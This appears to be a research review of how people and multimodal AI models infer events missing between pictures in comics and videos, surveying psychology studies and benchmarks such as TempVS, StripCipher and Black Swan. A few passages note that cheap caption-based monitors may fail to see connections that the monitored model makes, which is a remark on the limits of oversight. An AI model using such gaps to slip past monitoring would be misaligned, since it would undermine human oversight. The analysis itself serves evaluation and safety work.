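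This is a problem for any test of AI models that accepts a single correct answer. On the 4% strip, a model could be marked wrong for giving the most common human answer. A model that named the original event would have done what almost no reader could, possibly because the strip was in its training data. A score of 60% across the whole set would look mediocre to anyone who didn't know it was the human average. It would be fairer to collect human answers for each strip and compare the model's answers with those.

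Another group of 47 people saw only the first two panels and predicted what would happen next. They were right 38% of the time. The people who also saw the aftermath did much better, as we would expect if they were reasoning backward from the result. But 38% is high enough that a model that names the missing event correctly may have predicted it from the setup alone. One way to find out would be to hide the final panel and see whether the score drops.

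Some readers don't notice when a panel is missing. The Tilburg researchers chose their 60 strips from a larger set that 101 people had checked for gaps. Even in those 60, people recognized on average only 71% of the time that the main event was missing.

Agreement also depends on how much of the story people have seen. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which viewers watched more or less of a film clip before a shot that made sense only in light of earlier events. Those who had seen more were more likely to explain the connection and less likely to think a new event had begun. Scores on short strips may therefore understate how well people would agree on a gap in the middle of a long story. Agreement also depends on what the question asks. "He hit the tree" and "he wasn't looking where he was going and hit the tree" count as the same answer if the question is about the event,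 but not if it is about the cause.

### Experience and culture

Among people who already know how comics work, extra experience seems to make only a modest difference. Klomberg and Cohn scored their participants on how much they read and draw comics. In the first experiment, more experienced readers slowed down more only on panels after metaphors, and experience wasn't related to comprehensibility ratings. In the second, they slowed down more on panels after action stars, with a correlation of about 0.3. *Reading comics*, an eye-tracking study, found that experts make larger eye movements than non-experts, but found no significant difference in the number or length of their fixations.

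The gap between these readers and people who have rarely seen a picture story is much bigger. *Visual narrative comprehension* (Cohn, 2019) reviews decades of research on this, and Cohn's book *Who Understands Comics?* (2020) addresses the same question. In a study in Nepal, fewer than half of the respondents understood that a row of pictures ran from left to right. In Papua New Guinea, people who saw pictures of one man whose beard was growing longer thought the pictures showed four brothers.

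To make a bridging inference, a viewer first has to see the pictures as parts of one story, in which the same person can appear more than once. These viewers saw the boy with the ball and the man at the window as belonging to two separate scenes, so there was no missing event for them to infer.

Children seem to learn to recognize repeated characters separately from learning cause and effect. Three-year-olds can understand a cup, a hammer and a broken cup as a causal sequence, but children of four and under generally don't recognize a character repeated across panels as the same person. Children start to get good at inferring missing content at around five and keep improving for years. Those from less privileged backgrounds tend to recognize repeated characters later, possibly because they see fewer picture books.

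Exposure also affects what children draw. Nearly all six-year-olds in Japan, where manga is everywhere, could draw a coherent picture story. In an Egyptian village where children watched television but had little access to comics or illustrated books, only 4% to 8% of nine-year-olds could. Children may understand stories they can't draw, though. Japanese college students have outscored American ones on a comics comprehension test, but the test used manga.

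Exposure to comics is hard to separate from literacy and schooling, which often come with it. Some people may also be used to a different kind of picture story. The Arrernte of Central Australia tell stories with drawings in the sand, where one scene changes over time in the same space. Arrernte viewers had trouble reading comic strips as a sequence, perhaps because a strip shows the moments side by side. Several of these studies are decades old, and comics and phones may since have reached the places they describe. Still, the 49 people who agreed on two-thirds of the missing *Peanuts* events had an average age of 21 and a typical amount of experience with comics. A group that had never seen a comic strip might have agreed on very different answers.

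## How do multimodal models combine several images, and do they track the order of events?

A multimodal model turns each picture into a list of vectors (long strings of numbers) and puts those lists into one sequence with the text. This allows it to connect a thrown ball in one picture with a broken window in another, but nothing in the design makes it do so. The strongest models from 2024 and early 2025 were fairly good at finding the picture that shows a given event, but much worse at judging which of two events came first. In two 2026 benchmarks that also tested people, the best models scored 12 and 14 percentage points lower than the people.

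### How pictures enter the model

Qwen3-VL, a family of models that anyone can download, is a convenient example because the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes each part of the models. Suppose a user uploads the throwing picture and the window picture and asks what happened.

A vision encoder divides each picture into a grid of small patches and computes a vector for each one. A merger then compresses every 2×2 block of these vectors into a single visual token, which has the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. A picture of 1,200 patches therefore becomes 300 visual tokens. The language model's input sequence can hold about 256,000 tokens, enough for hundreds of such pictures.

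Compression can lose small details, such as a distant ball. Qwen3-VL partly makes up for this by taking extra vectors from three levels of the encoder and adding them to the first three layers of the language model. This technique, called DeepStack, doesn't lengthen the sequence.

The language model receives the tokens for the throwing picture, then those for the window picture, then the question. Each visual token has a position in time, height and width. The model marks this position by rotating parts of the token's vectors by an angle that depends on it, so that a comparison between two tokens reflects how far apart they are. Earlier Qwen models gave time, height and width separate blocks of each vector, which made long videos harder to follow. Qwen3-VL instead interleaves the three dimensions across the vector.

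The model then uses attention to move information between positions. It compares the query vector at each position with the key vectors at every position up to and including that one, then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The weight that position i gives to position j is exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d), divided by the sum of the same expression over all positions up to i, where q is the query, k is the key and d is the number of dimensions in each. Closer matches get larger weights, so a token for the shattered pane can draw heavily on the tokens for the ball, and the words of the answer can draw on both.

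In most of these models, a position can't draw on anything that comes after it, so the vectors for the throwing picture are the same whether the next picture shows a broken window or a friend catching the ball. Any connection between the throw and the broken window has to form at the window picture or later, perhaps while the model is writing its answer.

### Separate pictures, merged pictures and video

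When a user sends separate pictures, their order in the input gives the order of events. If the user pastes them side by side into one picture, the encoder processes them together, and the model has to work out the order from their positions or from labels drawn on them. If the software then shrinks the merged picture to fit a size limit, each panel also gets fewer tokens.

For video, the software samples frames, and Qwen3-VL puts a written timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group. Its predecessor based position numbers on the time in the video, which produced very large, widely spaced numbers for long videos. The Qwen Team found that written timestamps were simpler and more precise.

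Sampling frames can also remove the event that matters. *NarrativeTrack* (Ha, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave open models 20 frames from clips averaging 55 seconds, or roughly one frame every three seconds. A ball can break a window between two such frames, so a model may have to infer an impact that the original video shows clearly.

### Mixing up the pictures

Because later tokens draw on earlier ones, a model can also attribute the contents of one picture to another. *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 500 pairs of pictures. Models chose a caption for one picture in each pair. One option was correct, one described the other picture, and one combined the two. For example, a model shown yellow tulips in one picture and red roses in the other might say that the first contained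 both.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, favoured the correct caption when it was given only the target picture, but gave the three captions nearly equal probabilities when it was given both pictures. Park and colleagues also found this problem in Qwen3-VL-8B, though the severity varied by model.

They reduced it by running the model once for each picture, with the others blurred by random noise, and combining the results. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 53.3% to 61.4% on the harder part of one test, which requires matching captions to very similar pictures. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B went from 56.7% to 59.1%, so it either had less of the problem or benefited less from the fix.

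In the ball story, this kind of error could lead a model to report a ball in the window picture. That would look like an inference about the impact, but the model might only have put the ball in the wrong picture. A monitor couldn't tell which had happened from the word "ball" in the description.

### Nothing requires the missing event

Attention lets the model combine the two pictures, but it doesn't provide a dedicated representation of what happened between them. Whether the model represents the impact depends on what it learned in training.

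Much of that training consists of predicting text. Qwen3-VL's training data includes web pages and books with their pictures left in order. If the text after a picture of a broken window says that the ball went straight through, a model that has inferred the impact will predict the text better. Inferring the impact won't help if the text describes the man's jumper instead. A model could learn to infer many missing events this way, but it could also rely on which things tend to appear together in stories.

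A developer can add a more direct requirement. *ChronoVision* (2026) describes a model that sees a starting image and must then put six shuffled frames in order. An added component must predict the vectors that represent the scene's final state, which forces the model to represent more than the frames' order. In the ball story, however, the final state would be the broken window, so the model could still fail to represent the impact.

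### TempVS: recognizing events and ordering them

A model that gets a story wrong may have misread the pictures or lost track of their order. Song, Du and colleagues (2025) designed the TempVS benchmark, introduced in *Burn After Reading*, to separate these failures. The benchmark has 2,085 picture sequences, most five pictures long, from two cartoon series, films and people's photo albums. They used these sequences to write 15,192 multiple-choice questions and tested 38 models.

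The questions cover three tasks:

- **Event relations.** The model sees the pictures in order and decides whether a statement such as "Fred stood in the doorway after he drove his car" is true.
- **Sentence ordering.** The model sees the pictures in order and picks the right order for a shuffled set of sentences.
- **Image ordering.** The model reads the story in order and picks the right order for the shuffled pictures.

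Both ordering tasks have two versions, one with the original captions and one with short sentences that state only the main event. The version with captions is easier, perhaps because the captions give more detail and include words such as "then" and "finally".

| Task | Guessing | Best model | GPT-4o (Nov. 2024) | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event relations, two events | 50% | 60.3% (InternVL2.5-26B-MPO) | 58.3% | 82.5% |
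| Event relations, three events | 50% | 64.5% (GPT-4o) | 64.5% | 81.6% |
| Sentence ordering, short sentences | 20% | 79.8% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) | 53.4% | 81.2% |
| Sentence ordering, captions | 20% | 86.3% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) | 61.5% | 89.3% |
| Image ordering, short sentences | 20% | 41.0% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) | 22.6% | 79.1% |
| Image ordering, captions | 20% | 53.8% (InternVL2.5-78B-MPO) | 23.0% | 77.9% |

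The best open model was nearly as good as people at ordering sentences but far behind them at ordering pictures. GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the picture task. Most models with 7 billion parameters or fewer were close to chance on every task.

To check whether models could recognize the events, Song and colleagues added a grounding test, in which the model reads a description of one event and picks the picture that shows it. They then looked only at questions for which a model had matched every relevant event to its picture.

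GPT-4o passed this check on 60% of the two-event questions, but it answered only 60.1% of those correctly, compared with 58.3% overall. It could often say that one event was in picture 2 and another in picture 4, but still get wrong which came first. Its main problem on this task seems to be using the order rather than recognizing the events.

Recognition matters more for ordering sentences. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO got 96.6% of the short-sentence questions right when it had matched every event, compared with 79.8% overall. But it matched every event in only 18% of the sequences, and those were probably the easier ones.

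Asking the models to reason step by step also helped with only some tasks. It raised GPT-4o's score from 61.5% to 81.4% on ordering sentences and from 23.0% to 33.8% on ordering pictures. On two-event relations the score rose by only about two points, and on three-event relations it fell slightly.

### How much to trust the true-or-false scores

The true-or-false scores probably make the models look worse than they are. To remove questions that a model could answer without the pictures, Song and colleagues ran three text-only models and discarded any question that at least two got right. But on two-event statements, the text-only models had scored between 50% and 54%, about what guessing would give, so the filter must have removed many questions that these models had guessed correctly.

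After the filter, the text-only models scored between 18% and 30%, well below chance. This matters because InternVL2.5-78B-MPO is built on one of them, and probably shares some of its guessing habits. Its score on two-event statements was 67.6% before the filter and 58.5% after. (The filter makes more sense for sentence ordering, where the strongest text-only model had scored 53% to 61% without seeing any pictures, against 20% for guessing.)

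Some of the statements are also ambiguous. A fifth of the two-event templates place two sentences together without a word such as "before" or "after", and the statement counts as false if the sentences are in the wrong order. A model could reasonably read "Fred stood in the doorway. Fred drove his car." as two true facts with no set order. The five best models correctly rejected only 34% of these "false" statements, compared with 60% of the false statements that used "before".

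Even so, people scored above 80% on the same benchmark, and the models did poorly on clearly worded statements too. The models averaged 64% on statements with "before" and 60% on those with "after". Song and colleagues suggest that models do better when a statement mentions events in the order they happened.

Models were also less accurate at ordering events in adjacent pictures (54% on average) than events four pictures apart (59%), possibly because distant pictures look more different. Bridging inferences often have to connect adjacent pictures.

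However, TempVS doesn't test bridging, because Song and colleagues chose stories in which no event could easily be predicted from the ones before it, so that a model couldn't order them by common sense. In the ball story, anyone who knows that balls break windows can tell that the throw came first. Three strong models scored between 20% and 27% when asked to order the TempVS pictures without the text, and guessing would score 20%. People might also have struggled, since the pictures gave few clues to the order. CHROMIC and StripCipher, which the next section covers, are more relevant to missing events.

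### Does merging the pictures matter?

For its main results, TempVS joined each sequence into one wide picture of labeled panels separated by thin white bands, because some models accepted only one image and others had too little room for several. A critic might suspect that merging the images caused the poor scores.

Song and colleagues therefore sent the pictures separately to six of the models and found little difference. InternVL2.5-78B-MPO scored 59.7% on two-event relations with separate pictures and 58.5% with merged ones. On the ordering tasks it did somewhat better with merged pictures, scoring 79.8% instead of 73.8% on sentences and 41.0% instead of 37.0% on pictures. So merging doesn't explain the gap with people, at least for these models. (Whether merging affects safety checks is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

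### Reading comic panels in order

*Humor in Pixels* (Ryan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PixelHumor, a benchmark of 2,800 strips from *Peanuts*, *Garfield* and five other comics. For one task, they labeled each panel with a random number and asked models to list the numbers in reading order. Gemini 1.5 Pro ordered 64.5% of the strips correctly, GPT-4o 61.4%, and the best open model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 42.2%.

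Some errors had little to do with the story. Models miscounted the panels or kept listing numbers until they ran out of space. Many also followed a default reading order and ignored the random numbers.

Ryan and colleagues take the scores as evidence that models struggle with visual narrative. But their description suggests that the panels stayed in their original places on the page. If so, a model could get full marks by reading the numbers left to right and top to bottom, without understanding the story. A low score would then mainly show trouble with layout and labels. This is still a practical problem for anyone who wants a model to read comics, but it is weak evidence about whether the model can follow events.

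### Following a character through a video

To connect the man at the window with the man on his doorstep in an earlier picture, a model has to recognize that they are the same person. NarrativeTrack tests this with 1,006 questions about 406 video clips. Some are about whether a person is still present later in the clip, some are about how their actions, clothes or surroundings change, and some involve people who look alike.

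Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83.4%. GPT-4o scored 72.3%, and the best open model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, scored 57.0%. People averaged 96% on a random sample of the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because Ha and colleagues built the questions from its labels of actions, clothes and scenes, although people checked and corrected those labels.

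The benchmark includes 82 questions about the order of changes. GPT-4o got 51.2% of them right, but only 6.1% when Ha and colleagues reversed the frames. This is good evidence that it used the order of the frames and didn't just guess a plausible story. Gemini 3 Flash did best on these questions, with about 79% right across the three kinds of change.

Actions were the hardest changes to put in order. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly ordered 96% of the scene changes but only 49% of the action changes. The 49% is a rough estimate because it comes from 41 questions. Still, a model that can track a character's move from the garden to the house may lose track of what the character did there, and it would need that information to infer a missing event.

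Models also did better on questions that start at the beginning of a clip and ask about the end than on the reverse. The gap was about 18 points for GPT-4o and 21 for general-purpose open models. Ha and colleagues attribute this to language models processing text from left to right, but they didn't test that explanation. Their backward questions also differ from the backward inferences people make when a picture is missing, because the video had shown the earlier moment and the model only needed to find it.

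### Everyday photographs

*MMR-Life* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) tested 37 models on 2,646 questions about sets of mostly real-life images, with an average of seven images per question. In one example, a model must order several surveillance images by following the people who reappear in them. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score about 20%.

GPT-5, the best of the models, scored 58.7%, compared with 72.3% for 12 students who answered a smaller sample. It beat the students at spotting analogies (79% to 58%) but was far behind on questions about time (42% to 80%). When asked to identify the effect of a given cause, it scored 41% and the students scored 75%. When asked to choose the best explanation for an event, which is closer to backward inference, it scored 54% and the students scored 80%.

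The benchmark leaves out questions that three smaller models all answered correctly, which makes the remaining questions harder for models in particular. But this filtering is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points on questions about time, because GPT-5 did better than people on analogies from the same benchmark.

Li and colleagues also examined 140 errors each from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They attributed 32% to faulty reasoning and only 12% to misreading the images. As with TempVS, the models often recognized what the images showed but combined it incorrectly. Of the reasoning errors, 42% involved confusion about time and 24% reversed cause and effect.

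### Is the problem built in?

In *Order Matters*, Ianaro, Gabbrielli and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of an illustrated recipe, one correct and one altered, and asked which made sense. Their best model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B with extra training for the task, chose correctly 82% of the time when the altered recipe contained pictures from another dish, but only 62% of the time when two steps had been swapped. Models also tended to choose whichever version came first.

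They attribute these failures to the attention mechanism. In their account, the first picture has too much influence because each position can draw only on earlier ones, and the rotations that encode position give more weight to nearby pictures, so the model neglects the middle of the sequence. They report that two larger models from 2026, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, failed in the same ways.

But those failures included many invalid answers, which could have other causes, and Ianaro and colleagues didn't test whether changing the attention mechanism would fix the problem. Gemini models also use attention, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 79% on the NarrativeTrack ordering questions, which makes a hard limit less likely. The mechanism may make order harder to learn without preventing a well-trained model from learning it.

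Newer models have also ordered events better from images than text alone would allow. In *HAVEN* (2026), models had to put shuffled video shots back in order, and GPT-5.2 did best. When GPT-5.4 received only a written description of each shot, it did substantially worse than every model that saw the frames. GPT-5.2's score more than doubled when it received a full reference document about the video along with the frames.

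This is a problem for a monitor that saves money by captioning each image and passing the captions to a text model. The captions may leave out details that reveal the order, such as how far the ball has travelled or whether the pane is already cracked. Park and colleagues also tried captioning each picture separately and combining the captions, and found it ineffective. A target model that sees the pictures could therefore make a connection that its monitor cannot.

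None of these scores comes from the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. They are more useful for judging the older and smaller models that a company might choose as cheap monitors.

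## Can models work out an event that no image shows?

Multimodal models can often pick out a missing event when a researcher lists it among a few options. In every test that people also took, they outscored the models, usually by 12 to 25 percentage points. Many of the model scores come from systems such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, which newer models overtook long ago, so they don't show how large the gap is today. A right answer is also weaker evidence of a bridging inference than it seems, because a model can sometimes get it from the wording of the options or from a single picture.

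### The first comics test

Iyyer and colleagues showed their models three panels from an old comic book and tested them on the fourth in three ways. In the first test, the model saw the fourth panel's artwork with the text blacked out, and chose which of three lines belonged there. In the second, it chose which of three pictures came next. In the third, it had to match two lines of dialogue to two speech balloons, which meant working out who was talking.

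The first two tests each had an easy version, with wrong options chosen at random from the whole collection. The best model picked the right picture 86% of the time in that version, but it could do this by matching the drawing style. When the wrong options came from nearby pages, its score fell to 63%. The table gives the results for the harder versions and for the dialogue test, which had only one version.

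| Test | Guessing | Model that saw only the fourth panel | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the text | 33.3% | 59.6% | 61.0% | 84% |
| Choose the next picture | 33.3% | Not possible | 63.2% | 88% |
| Match dialogue to speakers | 50% | 65.2% | 70.9% | 87% |

Iyyer and colleagues produced the human scores by answering 100 questions of each kind themselves. They had built the test, so they may have done better than an ordinary reader would.

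In the third column, a model that never saw the first three panels chose the right text 59.6% of the time, and seeing those panels raised the score by only 1.4 points. The model was mostly matching words to the picture in the last panel. In one case, that panel contained something that looked like a creek, and the model chose a line about "catfish creek jail" over the correct one.

Many of the questions probably didn't involve a missing event. Iyyer and colleagues sorted 250 pairs of neighbouring panels by hand and found that 18% continued a conversation and 33% moved to a new subject in the same scene. About 35% continued an action, but even these don't necessarily leave out anything the reader has to infer.

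The networks were also far simpler than today's multimodal models. Their weakness still matters because a model can score well above chance on a test about stories while making almost no use of the story.

### Choosing the missing panel

*ComicsPAP* (Vivoli, Llabrés and colleagues, 2025) moved the gap inside the sequence. The models saw five consecutive panels, with one replaced by a question mark, and picked the missing panel from options taken from the same stretch of the story. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the largest model tested, got 46.9% right, compared with about 20% for guessing. The abstract describes the models as performing "near chance", which is true of several smaller models but not of Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

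The same model scored only 23.7% at picking the next panel, against 14.4% for guessing. Seeing what happened afterwards seems to have helped it, as it helps people with the *Peanuts* strips. The comparison is loose, because the next-panel questions had more options, and the question mark could also fall at the start or end of the five panels.

Training on about 99,000 examples of the benchmark's five kinds of question raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on the missing-panel task from 30.5% to 69.1%. The model may have learned to follow the stories better, but it may also have learned how the puzzle works, which drawings tend to sit next to each other, and how to format its answer. Either way, a low score without this training doesn't show that models of that size can't do the task. Vivoli and colleagues didn't test people, so we don't know how close 69% is to how well people would do.

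Baranwal, Kataria and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test in *Re:Verse*, using whole pages of the manga *Re:Zero*. InternVL3-8B, the best of the eight small open models they tested, picked the missing page 36.4% of the time when given two pages on either side, and 43.2% when given three. The models did better with three because they had more of the story. The researchers describe this as a paradox in which models do better with more pages missing, but by their own description of the test, one page is missing in both versions.

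There are other reasons to doubt these scores. They are all multiples of 1/44, so there were probably only 44 questions, and InternVL3-8B's improvement came to three more right answers. All eight models did improve, which is some evidence of a real effect. Baranwal and colleagues also shrank the pages to 224 pixels on one side, and most speech balloons would be hard to read at that size. They left out proprietary models partly because those models had probably seen such a popular manga in training.

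In *ComicVQA*, a newer benchmark (Gan, Brown and colleagues, 2026), the best proprietary model found the missing panel 62.6% of the time and the best open model 47.7%, while people scored over 83%. The gap was wider when the task was to choose which of four arrangements put the panels in the right order. The best proprietary model scored 46.4%, and people again scored over 83%. Gan and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on coarse cues to time and struggle with fine visual detail.

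Picking a panel is an odd way to test for a bridging inference, though, because one of the options shows the event. A model could choose correctly without inferring that the ball hit the glass, just by picking the drawing that contains both the ball and the window, or the one where the boy's shadow falls the same way as in the panels on either side. Errors are just as hard to interpret, because a model might infer that the ball broke the window and still choose the wrong one of two similar drawings.

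### Saying what happened

Other researchers put the options into words. In *Beyond Single Frames*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called StripCipher from 896 comic strips without dialogue, so that a model couldn't get the plot from speech balloons. In one task, they blanked out the second-to-last panel and asked what was happening in it, with four possible answers. GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68%, compared with 82% for people who answered a sample of 100 questions.

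This test is the closest in this section to the missing-event experiment, because the model still sees the end state. However, the blank marks where the gap is, which silently removing the picture would not do.

Wang and colleagues also asked what was happening in a whole strip and what it implied. GPT-4o answered 61.6% of those questions correctly, compared with 80% for people. InternVL2.5-26B, an open model, scored less than a percentage point below GPT-4o.

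GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a Gemini model drafted candidate answers. Annotators picked the best one as the correct answer, and had to correct a draft or write their own in only about 28% of cases. The plausible mistakes among the drafts became wrong options. GPT-4o may therefore have scored higher because it was choosing among sentences in its own style, or lower because some of the wrong options were errors it had already made. It is hard to tell which effect was larger.

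GPT-4o also did much worse when it had to put shuffled strips back in order, getting 24% of them right when people got 80%. A reader who understands that the throw led to the broken window would seldom put the broken window first. So GPT-4o may have been naming the kind of event that usually precedes a given ending, without following how the strip got there. The ordering task is scored more strictly, though, because every panel has to be in the right place. A four-panel strip has 24 possible orders, so 24% is much better than guessing.

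*CHROMIC* (Hou, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 998 pages of Western and Japanese comics, with four-option questions about most of them. Some questions follow an action across panels. Others are about a character's motives, what would happen next, or what would have happened if one panel had been different. GPT-4o scored 50.7% and Gemini 2.0 scored 48.2%, while people scored 67.9% on a sample.

Humans scored 68%, which suggests that many of the questions are very hard or have more than one defensible answer. An AI model wrote the first drafts of the questions, and one set of its instructions called for questions that "even GPT itself can hardly resolve". In one example, a shark circles a boy's sailing boat until a black hole opens in the sea and swallows the boy. The model being tested must choose the least likely next event. The official answer is that the hole vanishes and the boat floats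 back up, but a reader could reasonably think this plausible in a story where a black hole has already opened in the sea.

GPT-4o scored highest on questions about motives that connect distant panels (57%) and lowest on prediction questions (44%). People also find it easier to reason back from a result than to predict one. But each type seems to have had only 110 to 120 questions, so the similarity to people could be chance.

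### Hiding the middle of a video

*Black Swan* (2024) is probably the hardest test to solve by shortcuts. It uses 1,655 short YouTube clips, most under ten seconds, of accidents, pranks and other mishaps. Each clip is divided into the lead-up, the surprising event and the aftermath. In the task closest to bridging, a model sees the lead-up and aftermath and picks one of three explanations for what happened between them. GPT-4o scored 65.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.7% and a person 90.0%.

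The wrong options came mostly from people. Annotators first watched the lead-up and wrote down what they thought would happen. Then they saw the aftermath and crossed out the guesses that no longer fitted, and those became wrong options. A model that looks only at the lead-up and predicts the obvious next event will therefore tend to choose wrongly. For the ball story, one such option might be that the friend catches the ball, which is a sensible guess until the man appears behind the broken pane. (Some clips didn't yield enough rejected guesses, and for those the third option is just a description of the lead-up, which is easier to dismiss.)

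Inference probably accounts for only part of the 25-point gap. In a companion task, the models saw the whole clip, including the event, and picked the best description. GPT-4o scored 79.3% and a person 95.3%, a gap of 16 points even though the event was visible. The comparison is rough because the two tasks didn't use identical questions. In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree and the ornaments fly at a woman. Every model failed a question about the hidden event that depended on noticing that she ends up on the floor and he doesn't.

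Another experiment suggests that perception is part of the problem. LLaVA-Video, an open model, answered 58.6% of a sample of 150 questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 65.0% when it was given human-written captions for the two visible parts, and to 68.6% when it was also given a human-written comparison of them. That is still far below 90%, even though the comparison does part of the model's task by stating what changed between the start and the end.

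The official answer in *Black Swan* is a guess that fits both ends of the clip, and it can be false. For about a fifth of the questions, the full video showed that all of the annotator's surviving guesses were wrong. GPT-4o agreed with the official answer 57% of the time on those questions and 67% on the rest. Using answers that may be false is reasonable for a test of bridging, since a good inference can be wrong. But a high score would show only that a model reasons from the visible parts much as people do, not that it can find out what happened.

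### A system that guesses first and looks later

Researchers call the general problem visual abductive reasoning, or finding the most likely explanation for an incomplete set of pictures or clips. *AbductiveMLLM* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a version in which one event in a series of clips is hidden and the model has to describe it in its own words.

Their system starts by captioning the visible clips. GPT-4o mini, working only from those captions, then suggests many possible missing events. A second component compares each suggestion with the video. It turns the opening, the suggestion and the ending into vectors, which we can call I, Y and F, and computes

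score(Y) = cos(I + Y, F),

where cos is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A suggestion scores well if adding it to the opening gives something close to the ending. For the ball story, "boy throws a ball" plus "the ball hits the window" should land near "man behind a broken pane", and "boy throws a ball" plus "the friend catches it" should not. Training on correct and incorrect explanations teaches the component to place the vectors so that this sum works.

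The best suggestions go to a multimodal model, which uses them and the clips to write the final explanation. During training, an image generator also produces a version of the hidden scene, and its errors help adjust the rest of the system.

Chang and colleagues report that this method beats earlier specialized systems and general multimodal models on the standard benchmarks. It also shows how much of the task doesn't require images. A model generates the candidate explanations from a few captions and general knowledge of the world, and the video is used mainly to rule out the bad ones.

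### How dated are the scores?

The raw scores in these tests aren't comparable, because guessing gives 25% on some and 33% on others. A rough correction is to divide the model's margin above guessing by the human margin. By this measure, GPT-4o reached 79% of the human margin on StripCipher's blanked panels, 67% on explaining whole strips, 60% on the CHROMIC questions and 56% on the hidden middles in *Black Swan*. It did worst where people had written most of the wrong options and best where AI models had drafted them, although the tests differ in many other ways.

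GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and even recent papers may test older models. CHROMIC, which Hou and colleagues presented in March 2026, reports results for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Grok 3. The ComicVQA scores, from July 2026, are the latest from a missing-panel task that include a human comparison. The closest result for a newer model we can name is GPT-5's on the everyday photographs in the previous section, where it was well behind the students at choosing the best explanation for an event.

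The strongest models of late 2026 may do much better, but a higher score on one of these benchmarks could come from better visual perception, better guessing or better inference.

### What a right answer proves

Suppose a model sees the throw and the broken window and has to choose what happened in between:

- The ball smashed the window.
- The boy painted the fence.
- The man cooked dinner.
- It began to snow.

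A model can get this right without connecting the two pictures. It would succeed if it saw only the second picture, or if it saw neither but chose the first option because that is the only dramatic one and stories tend to be about dramatic things.

Researchers try to remove the worst of these questions by text-only filtering, as TempVS did. Hou and colleagues did several rounds of filtering, then tested models on the remaining questions without the pictures. GPT-4o scored 30.4% without the pictures and 50.7% with them, so the comic pages clearly mattered. Qwen-Max scored 36.3% without the pictures and 39.7% with them, so even after filtering, it could get about three-quarters of its margin over guessing from the text alone.

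The filter also depends on the models used, since a stronger model may detect hints in the wording that a weaker one missed.

A bigger limitation is that passing the filter shows that a model needs at least one picture, but not that it needs both. If the options were that a ball, a burglar, a bird or a falling branch broke the window, a text-only model couldn't tell which was right, so the question would pass the filter. But a model that saw only the boy throwing the ball could still answer it, without knowing that any window was broken. To rule this out, researchers would have to hide each picture in turn and check that the score drops both times. Iyyer and colleagues came close to doing this in 2016 when they hid the earlier panels, and the result reflected poorly on their models.

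Letting the model answer in its own words instead of choosing from options seems better, but it makes the answers harder to mark. For 20 of the *Black Swan* videos, human raters gave people's explanations of the hidden event an average of 4.11 out of 5 for correctness and GPT-4o's 3.41. An automatic marker, which compared each explanation with a set of reference answers, scored GPT-4o higher, at 2.08 against 1.92 for people. Reasonable explanations lost marks if they were missing from the references. *Semantic Similarity is a Spurious Measure of Comic Understanding* (2026) raises a related objection, after an attempt to measure how well models could describe comic pages for blind readers.

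### The same task without pictures

If language models can fill gaps in written stories, a sensible sentence about what happened between two pictures is weak evidence of how the model used the pictures. Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker tested this ability in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* in September 2026. They cut one to three sentences out of short stories, news articles, encyclopedia entries and the written stories that go with photo albums, and had 20 open language models write the missing part.

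GPT-4.1 mini rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency, faithfulness to the surrounding text and how well the passage connected what came before and after it. The average was 3.80. The models being rated saw no images but could still usually write a passage that fitted.

Gemma-2-2B, one of the smallest models in the study, got the top rating, 4.02. With the same instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B got 3.64, although its passages were closer to the missing originals on automatic measures of similarity. Hossain and colleagues conclude that size doesn't predict quality on this task. The result may equally mean that the automated rater gives higher ratings to smooth, informative prose. On a sample of 300 passages, its ratings correlated with those of human raters at only about 0.6.

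Neither kind of score measures whether the model inferred the right event. "The ball sailed through the air and shattered the glass" and "a branch came down in the wind and shattered the glass" are both fluent and both lead to a broken window, but only the first accounts for the throw.

Asking models to reason step by step raised the ratings of the written stories by only 0.6%. It helped GPT-4o more with the hidden video events, where its score on a sample of 150 questions rose from 71.8% to 77.1%. Some of the model's remaining errors came from assuming that things had happened as they usually do. In one clip, it reasoned that a garbage truck had picked up the garbage, when the truck had malfunctioned. General knowledge makes bridging inferences possible, but here GPT-4o relied on it over the evidence on the screen.

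### An experiment that would settle more

Psychologists have materials that avoid many of these problems, but no published study seems to have tested multimodal models on them. The Mayer frog stories and Klomberg and Cohn's *Peanuts* strips both come with records of what people thought had happened.

A useful experiment would show a model the pictures one at a time and, after each end state, ask it to describe the story so far. The question shouldn't mention a gap. Each episode would come in five versions:

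- **Complete.** The model sees the bridging event.
- **Gap.** The experimenter removes the bridging picture without saying so.
- **No setup.** The model sees the end state but not the pictures that lead up to it.
- **No ending.** The model sees the setup and has to say what it expects.
- **Wrong setup.** The end state follows the setup from a different episode.

The saxophone episode would be a good first test. Nobody who saw only the picture of the man peering into his saxophone would guess that there was a frog inside. If a model says that the frog jumped in when it has seen both the frog leaping and the man looking, and says so much less often when either picture is missing, it must have connected the two. The picture of feet sticking out of a pond is less useful, because anyone can tell from it alone that somebody fell in.

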